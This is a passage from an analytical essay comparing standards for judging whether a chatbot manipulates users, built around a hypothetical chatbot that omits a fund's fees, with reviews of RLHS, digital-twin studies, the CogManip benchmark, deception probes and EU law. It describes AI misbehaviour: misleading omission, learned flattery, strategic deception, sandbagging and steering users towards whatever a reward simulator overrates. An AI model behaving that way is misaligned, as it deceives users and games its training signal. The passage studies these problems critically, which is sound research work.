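A more recent approach changes when people give feedback. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

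In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of the three televisions on offer had it, while a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight correctly said that none did. Another language model simulated both the customer and the rater during training, so no human endorsed anything at that stage.

The researchers then tested chatbots trained in each way by having 200 people use them to shop for products with particular required features. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

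| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer could not have used the first ratings to choose between the chatbots. The gap in regret is large and comes from real people, but the task made hindsight easy because whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple matter of fact. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so the second rating couldn't be used to detect a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

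Simulation can also reduce the effect of luck, which makes Maya's later regret a poor guide. A simulator can run hundreds of possible futures and average over them, but it would still need information about how much she minds paying fees and how she behaves in a crash.

### Simulating one person and simulating a crowd

Researchers have tried to capture such facts in digital twins, which are language models given extensive information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and surveys. Their updated results use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins chose the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most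 common answer would have scored 59.3%, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. The twins' score was therefore about two-thirds of the way from the most-common-answer score to the participants' own consistency. But in games with real money, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from 19 new studies on subjects ranging from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Each twin was given its human's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of how close their answers came to people's real ones. A model given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, one given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only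 0.20. A twin can score well by predicting how people usually answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires.

Predicting how someone will change her mind is harder still. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in Britain read online comments about subjects such as universal basic income, and asked six models to predict each person's view afterwards. Given each person's starting view, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, but the average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5-Mini's average error was 0.82 points, but its overall bias was only 0.01 because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The predictions failed without the real starting views, and demographic and personality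 data didn't reliably improve them.

That cancelling makes groups easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that used no individual records and was right 84.3% of the time about which of two groups would score higher. In five experiments, Park and colleagues' twins were good at predicting which effects would be larger (a correlation of 0.92), but the typical predicted effect was 4.9 times too big.

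Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that digital twins can predict a group's response well while predicting individuals' answers poorly. In one experiment, a change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94, which is fairly close. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments they examined was 0.028.

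These results concern people's present opinions or their reactions to a few comments. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested something closer to what a defensive system needs to predict. They gave five models demographic profiles of the voters who took part in America in One Room, the weekend of deliberation in Dallas. The models answered the questionnaire as those voters, before and after reading balanced briefings.

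The real voters became 0.21 points less hostile toward supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1 predicted that they would become 0.50 points more hostile. Three models got the direction right but predicted changes five to seven times as large as the real one, and DeepSeek V3 predicted almost no change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both predicted that hostility would fall by 0.75 points, even though the articles contained no political arguments.

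The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the real voters did much more than read. Reading alone changed opinions very little in earlier polls, so DeepSeek's prediction might be right for people who only read a briefing. All five models are also about a year old or older, and newer ones may do better, though Wang and colleagues found that later versions were only modestly better at predicting individuals.

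### When most warnings are wrong

Even a checker that predicts fairly well can give unreliable warnings if manipulation is rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and the checker flags 90% of those but also 5% of acceptable replies. Out of 10,000 replies, 200 are manipulative, and the checker flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable replies. Only 180 of the 670 flagged replies, or about 27%, are manipulative, so when Maya sees a warning, the reply is probably acceptable.

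For 90% of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2%. When a problem is rarer, a smaller share of the warnings is right. Sharma and colleagues found their most common severe problem at a rate of 1 in 1,300, and at that rate only about 1 in 73 of this checker's warnings would be right.

The same checker could still be good at comparing chatbots. If *p* is the share of manipulative replies, the share it flags is

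0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

The checker would flag 6.7% of replies from a chatbot that manipulates 2% of the time, and 13.5% from one that does so 10% of the time. With a few thousand replies from each, a regulator could easily tell them apart without knowing which warnings were right. This works only if the checker makes errors at the same rate for both chatbots. If one mostly answers questions about money, and the checker often misjudges those, the comparison could be badly wrong.

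### Ground truth, shared bias and private data

Knowing that a checker catches 90% of manipulative replies would require a set of replies whose readers have actually gone through the inquiry. Such human trials are very expensive, and benchmarks that count manipulative tactics don't measure what readers would endorse after the inquiry.

A modest amount of human data can correct predictions about groups. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to estimate how much American Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. Its estimates differed from the human results by about 26 points on average, and a correction based on 500 people's answers reduced the difference to under 4. But they point out that this kind of correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lacked. If a twin can't predict whether Maya would stay in the index fund, knowing its average error across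 savers doesn't help her.

The checker may also share the faults of the system it checks. Suppose the chatbot left out the fees because much of its training text presents a 1% fee as normal. A checker trained on similar text might rate the omission as unimportant and predict that Maya would too. It could do very well on ordinary cases and still miss nearly all the cases where it shares the chatbot's fault. A checker from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

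Liang and colleagues argue that errors in their simulator give a chatbot no incentive to distort the facts, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product. That seems right, but the chatbot can still get better ratings by steering people towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator overrates managed funds, for example, the chatbot will learn to recommend them.

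Peng and colleagues found that digital twins behave more rationally than the people they represent, and Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys didn't correct this bias in economic games. The bias is an especially difficult problem for Tarsney, who wanted to judge the reply by Maya's own standard. An overly rational twin of Maya would compare the fees and stay calm during a crash, so a checker that relied on it would judge the reply by the standard of a sensible investor.

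Better personal prediction also requires personal data. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study lasted about two hours, though a random fifth of each transcript gave 67.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for the full transcript. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 Germans from an existing household survey. Their best results were 78.8% on a closeness measure like Peng and colleagues' and a correlation of 0.59. They suggest that companies could build similar twins from customer records and repeat surveys.

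A model that can predict which facts would change Maya's mind would help a defensive system choose what to show her, but it would also help a fund company choose what to hide from her. Kinzinger and Hartmann used models that anyone can download, so in principle she could run her twin on her own computer and keep her brokerage statements private.

### Adding context without a verdict

A defensive system could avoid much of this by adding both funds' fees and the twenty-year sums instead of judging the reply. It could also mention that some people pay a manager to stop them from selling in a panic. Maya knows whether she is one of those people, so the system doesn't need her records.

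Mistakes also do less harm with notes than with warnings. An unnecessary note takes Maya ten seconds to read, whereas a false warning accuses an honest company of manipulation. Anyone can check the fees against the funds' own documents, and researchers can test whether the notes bring readers' views closer, on average, to those of people who have studied a briefing. Asking readers whether a note helped wouldn't be enough, because participants in Liang and colleagues' study rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

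Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism". It doesn't ban misleading statements, but speakers can't prevent a reply from appearing beside their statements. He thinks governments and technology companies would have less chance to single out opinions they dislike if all AI-generated content carried notes. But people may stop reading notes that appear under everything.

Adding context doesn't avoid shared bias, because someone still has to choose which facts to include. A system that treats fees as unimportant will leave them out of its note, and Maya may take the note as a sign that nothing else is missing. Tarsney suggests training on feedback from a random sample of the public, which should reduce political bias but won't help with facts that most people overlook. It would be safer to combine notes from several developers and let supporters of each fund propose additions.

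Tarsney also argues that a defensive system has an advantage, even over a more capable opponent. Giving people information and time can be enough to lead them towards the view they would reach by themselves, while a deceiver has to work against that tendency and keep its lies consistent. The advantage is smaller in Maya's case, because the chatbot told no lies and she had no plans to look further. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against one, so truth may have little advantage in a single conversation. Corrections worked, but they required a second conversation, and few people will want one after every reply.

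## Are the other available standards easier to apply?

A note that lists both funds' fees can help Maya without anyone judging the chatbot's reply. But a regulator who wants to penalise the chatbot's owner has to judge the reply, and under an outcome test that judgment depends on what Maya would endorse after a weekend's study. Under other standards, the regulator would instead consider the tactics in the reply, the system's reasons for using them, the truth of its sentences, or what Maya would have done without it. These standards are easier to apply only if the evidence they require is easier to get.

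### Looking for tactics

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) gave an early definition of manipulation by language models in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They call a message manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. This definition combines the three usual accounts of manipulation. Their examples include charm, guilt trips and "negging" (making someone feel bad about herself and implying that her preferred choice confirms it).

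The definition separates manipulation from error by whether the system benefits, and it doesn't require any intention. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit by the system's training objective. Suppose the developer rewarded Maya's chatbot in training for every customer who moved to the managed fund. Her move then benefits the system, and the reply is manipulative if ignoring fees counts as a faulty state of mind. If the developer trained it on customers' ratings instead, the same reply benefits the system only if it earns a better rating. So an evaluator needs the training records, which the company may not want to share. Kenton and colleagues also allow the evaluator to infer the objective from how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations, but Tarsney objects that this brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI.

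Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could cover a joke that briefly misleads the listener or a story with a plot twist. They accept this because they would rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Michael Klenk replies that a definition made of several criteria has the false positives of each, and that the cases it covers need different remedies. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but won't do much about a guilt trip.

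*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* drops the benefit requirement. It counts an output as manipulative if the output is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. The paper concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice because they can occur together, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames a client about her body in the same session.

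The reply to Maya is hard to classify for a similar reason. The award and the experienced team are real and may be slightly relevant. The reply misrepresents the funds only if the fees it omits matter enough, and an evaluator needs some view of what a saver should know to decide that. An outcome test takes that view from Maya, but under this standard the evaluator has to supply it.

A benchmark can make such judgments more uniform. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios about shopping, life plans, emotional troubles, political issues and unclear rules. Each model received a hidden instruction stating its main objective and talked to the user for four turns. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of the same model then scored all 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including fabrication, false urgency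 and emotional blackmail. Trained human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations.

The four models that averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150 (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6) also ranked high on a public leaderboard of general ability. Yue and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more prone to manipulate, which they say fits observations from Google DeepMind. But GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ability score and was not in the high-risk group, so a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk.

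This method can score a conversation within seconds, without anyone having to ask what a real user would endorse. But the total is hard to interpret, because a model can get 30 points either for using three tactics at full strength or for showing a faint trace of all fifteen. Some tactics also seem to matter far more than others. Yue and colleagues rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra point for faking authority was associated with a drop of 0.126 in that rating. An extra point for "tactical deception", one of the three most common tactics, was associated with a drop of only 0.010, which could be due to chance. Higher scores for "strategic sandbagging", another of the three, were associated with more resistance.

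Overall, higher manipulation scores went with much lower resistance (a correlation of −0.89). But the users were language models, which have so far been poor at simulating how people change their minds. The same correlation with human users would be strong evidence that the scores track harm. The correlation also compares 65 averages, one for each model in each kind of scenario, so it doesn't show whether a particular conversation misled anyone.

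None of the 15 tactics is simply leaving something out, but Yue and colleagues include concealing facts in their description of the informational tactics, so a judge might give Maya's reply a few points for obfuscation. An advertisement for a fund that suits her perfectly would score higher if it were full of false urgency.

Wording alone may not reveal a tactic either. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a friendly conversation. Yue and colleagues' benchmark partly allows for this by having each model write down its thoughts, which the judge can read but the user can't. The judge therefore assesses the model's method and also looks for evidence of what the model was trying to do.

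Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025, focuses instead on whether a model could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. That is reasonable to check before releasing a model, but a model with a dangerous ability to persuade can still give Maya an honest answer.

### Why the system chose those words

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation depends on why someone chose a method of influence. On this view, manipulators don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it helps her do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. The method needn't be dry argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can also help.

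According to Klenk, an honest persuader would have chosen another method if the first hadn't revealed reasons, whereas a manipulator would have kept it as long as it worked. In one of his examples, a politician gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning their votes. Her arguments do reveal reasons, but she would have used something else if it had won more votes, so on his account she manipulates them. She would probably pass an outcome test, because the voters may well endorse their choice after a month in the library. Klenk doesn't require her to care about the voters' goals, just as a marketer can put up a poster with a medicine's actual benefits without caring about everyone who walks past.

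Klenk's criterion can also apply to software that has no intentions, if we consider the function of its choices. On this reading, a recommender system is manipulative if it picks the next video because the video will hold a viewer's attention, rather than because it gives her a reason to watch. For a chatbot, we would ask whether training favoured sentences about awards because they inform customers or because they sell funds.

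An evaluator could investigate this without examining the model's internals. Suppose he runs Maya's question 100 times with a document saying that independent judges chose the award winner, and 100 times with one saying that the winner paid for the prize. If the chatbot cites the award to recommend the fund in 84 replies with the first document and 81 with the second, then whether the award is a good reason has almost no effect on whether the chatbot uses it. If the numbers are 84 and 6, the effect is large.

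This takes much less effort than having a thousand savers think for a weekend, but it shows only a tendency of the chatbot and can't explain why it wrote a particular reply. Incompetence could also produce the first result, since a chatbot that fails to identify paid awards as worthless would keep citing them. A well-meaning adviser also passes the criterion even if their explanations regularly mislead people.

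We could also ask whether a speaker thinks what she says is a good reason for the choice, and whether she means to give relevant, true information without hiding her aims. A salesman who thinks awards are meaningless fails the first test if he uses one to sell Maya a fund, and he fails the second if he knows the fund never won it. These questions suit people, who have views about awards and can lie about them. With a chatbot, an evaluator could ask in a fresh conversation whether an industry award is a good reason to choose a fund. If the answer is usually no, the reason the model gave Maya is inconsistent with its answers elsewhere. But models' answers can change with the wording of a question, so the evaluator would need to ask in many ways.

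### Looking inside the model

Thormann wants to identify strategic deception, not ordinary mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and convinces her by linking to a forum post. Under Tarsney's definition, the answer is deceptive because she would not believe it if she had seen the relevant information. Thormann thinks the model has only made a mistake, since it represents the claim as true.

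Under Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe a false claim, internally represents that claim as false, and acts because of two states. One works like a desire for her to believe the claim, and the other like a belief that its behaviour will make her believe it. These states don't have to be conscious or full human beliefs and desires. A thermostat has very simple states of this kind about the current and target temperatures, but it can't deceive anyone because it has none about what other agents believe.

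Dung's account falls between Thormann's and Tarsney's because it requires only that the false beliefs serve the system's goals. As Thormann reports it, a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to explain or predict what the system does. The emoji answer could qualify if the model's goal is to please users and a link makes them happier. So could flattery that a model learned because users gave it bad ratings for contradicting them. Thormann would exclude such flattery unless the model adjusted it flexibly to what each user was likely to believe. Dung's definition sets only a minimum, and he adds dimensions, such as how skilful a system is, to compare the risks from different deceivers.

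Finding the states that Thormann describes requires access to the model's internal workings. Researchers typically give a model many true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a second program, called a probe, to tell from that activity which statements are true. If the probe succeeds, the activity may amount to something like belief, though researchers dispute this. They would also have to find the desire-like state and show that it helped cause the reply.

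Even with perfect probes, Thormann's definition would be hard to apply to Maya's case, because it requires a false claim and nobody will know for twenty years whether the managed fund will leave her with more money. An evaluator could instead check whether the system represented the fees as important while aiming to make her think they weren't. If it left the fees out because training had made it favour cheerful answers, the reply isn't strategic deception.

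Thormann grants that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception, but argues that a system with these states can adapt its behaviour to what each listener believes, so it will probably deceive more successfully than one that merely makes errors. That seems right if the concern is whether an AI system might hide its plans from its developers, but it is less convincing for consumer protection. A web page that a company has optimised through thousands of automatic trials can cost many customers money without adapting to any of them individually.

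### Checking for falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, argues that the differences between AI systems and people are an opportunity to set more precise standards of truthfulness for AI. Its main standard is that a system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. This standard requires neither a theory of tactics nor access to the model.

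This standard applies to what the system said, not to how anyone reacted. A checker can therefore establish once, for every reader, that the managed fund charges 1.1%. The checker needs to know the facts and what current systems can be expected to recognise, but nothing about Maya. The standard would also handle the seahorse emoji sensibly, since a system that could look up the official emoji list would be at fault for getting it wrong. It becomes stricter as systems improve, so a mistake that is excusable now may count as negligent later.

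Someone still has to decide what chance of falsehood is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 3% per claim, and a chatbot makes 37 claims in a conversation, about as many as the persuasive systems made in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If each claim has exactly a 3% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that all 37 are true is 0.97³⁷, or about 32%. About two-thirds of such conversations would therefore contain at least one false claim, even though each claim met the limit.

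A more basic problem is who decides what is true. The Alignment Forum post *truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that a truthfulness standard in practice requires credibility: the people or procedures enforcing it must accept what a system says. The easiest way to comply may then be to say whatever they will accept. For instance, if the enforcers trusted a ratings agency paid by the fund company, a chatbot could repeat the agency's errors without penalty. This is a serious worry for disputed subjects, but hardly one for fees, which anyone can look up.

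The reply to Maya meets the standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods because every sentence in it is true. The follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues recommend don't help if she never thinks to ask them, and Tarsney adds that a capable system could answer them misleadingly without saying anything false. He still considers the standard a good training objective, but wants a higher one as well.

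The truth standard is easy to apply until someone uses follow-up questions to catch misleading truths. Suppose Maya asks the chatbot whether she would change her mind after a day of independent research, and it says no. To check whether that answer is true, someone has to find out what she would conclude after that day, which is nearly the same problem as finding out what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

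### What would she have done otherwise?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* quotes the 2023 draft, which has the same main elements as the final text. For the ban to apply, an AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must as a result take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

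The comparison is with what Maya would have done without the technique, so nobody has to imagine her after a weekend's study. She would have left her money in the index fund out of inertia, so the reply caused a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. That remains true even if she sells in every crash and would endorse paying a manager to stop her. Article 5 relies on its requirement of significant harm to exclude such harmless cases, and an authority decides what counts as significant. Tarsney's definition has no such threshold, but it depends on which fund she would prefer.

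Her baseline is still hypothetical, and nobody can observe it after she has read the reply. But a company can estimate the baseline for many customers with an ordinary experiment that withholds the reply from some of them. The company doesn't need to write a balanced briefing or pay anyone to study one.

It's doubtful that Article 5 covers her case. An authority would have to decide that leaving out the fees was a deceptive technique and that losing about $22,000 over twenty years is significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, so a one-sided sales pitch isn't automatically illegal. Article 5 seems better suited to extreme cases, such as a chatbot that frightens a confused pensioner into giving away her house.

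*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that the Act doesn't go far enough even for serious harm. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent a chatbot from reinforcing someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. It would be hard to say which conversation led to a decision the user wouldn't otherwise have made. Krook also doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will protect them. They can become attached to it anyway, and there is some evidence that such labels increase their trust.

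Consumer law fits Maya's case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers traders who mislead consumers, whether or not they use AI. A trader may not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision if the omission is likely to change that consumer's decision about a purchase. The "average consumer" here means someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If the trader could have foreseen that a practice was likely to affect a particularly vulnerable group, the court considers an average member of that group instead.

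This rule is closer to a hypothetical-endorsement test than Article 5 is. "Otherwise" here means "if the trader had included the information", so a judge has to imagine a better-informed customer. But the judge imagines a typical customer who has learned one missing fact, not Maya after she has seen everything relevant and thought it over. The judge can therefore rule against a reply that hides a fund's fees without collecting any evidence about Maya, such as whether she panics in a market crash.

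The drawback is that the average consumer may not want what Maya wants. The directive also applies only to commercial practices. It would cover a fund company's own chatbot, and probably one that earned a commission on the sale, but it is less clear whether it would cover a general-purpose chatbot with nothing to gain from her choice. It would not cover a political chatbot that tells voters half the truth.

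### The developers' own rules

Companies that build chatbots have also written rules on manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles the publicity principle, except that the speaker applies it to itself.

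The constitution comes closest to hypothetical endorsement in its discussion of reliance. Whether someone's reliance on Claude for a task is acceptable depends partly on whether she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a working program may not want to learn how to write it. Maya might happily let a chatbot fill in her tax return every year but be dismayed to find that she could no longer choose a fund without it.

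Anthropic doesn't say how long she should reflect or what she should know, and for this purpose it may not need to. Claude can ask her, or notice that she said she wanted to learn, and a wrong guess usually does her little harm. A regulator couldn't fine anyone on the same basis, because two reasonable people could disagree about what she would endorse and neither could prove they were right.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. They count hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so a reply can break the rule without containing a false sentence. But the assistant must also have an agenda, and it is hard to say that the chatbot had one if it left out the fees because it habitually writes short, cheerful answers.

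Both companies' rules can guide a model while it writes a reply, when no evaluator could run a trial. To find out whether the model follows them, someone has to test its replies with one of the other standards.

### The verdicts on Maya's reply

In the table, the chatbot told Maya about the award and the experienced team but left out the fees. She moved her money out of the index fund, where it would otherwise have stayed.

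| Standard | What an evaluator must know | Verdict on this one reply | What the standard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's outcome test | What Maya would endorse after seeing the public information and thinking it over | Manipulative if she would stay in the index fund | Bad methods that lead to a choice she endorses |
| Kenton and colleagues' definition | The system's training objective, and whether ignoring fees is a faulty state of mind | Manipulative if her move earned the system a reward and the fault led to it | Misleading replies that earn the system nothing |
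| *CogManip*'s scoring | The conversation and the model's written thoughts | Perhaps a few points for obfuscation, with no pass mark | What the reply did to a real person |
| Klenk's indifference | Why the system mentioned the award | Manipulative if it would have used the award however little it meant | Well-meant replies that mislead |
| Thormann's strategic deception | What the model represents as true, and what it aims to make her believe | None on which fund will do better; deceptive about fees only if it aimed to mislead her | Mistakes and trained habits |
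| Dung's minimal account | Whether false beliefs in customers serve the system's goals | Evidence that it can deceive, if they do and this explains the omission | False beliefs that serve no goal |
| Negligent falsehood | The facts about the funds, and what current systems should recognise | Passes | Omissions |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | What she would have done without the reply, whether it used a banned technique, and how much harm followed | Doubtful | Smaller losses, and slow influence over many conversations |
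| EU consumer law | Whether an average saver needs to know the fees and would choose differently | Unlawful if the chatbot's owner sells the fund and the average saver would stay in the index fund | Politics, personal advice and unusual customers |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether the reply exploited a weakness or bypassed her reasoning | Probably breaks the rules if the model knew that the fees mattered | Omissions the model doesn't recognise as important |
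| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whether the omission served an agenda | Breaks the rule if it did | Omissions out of habit |
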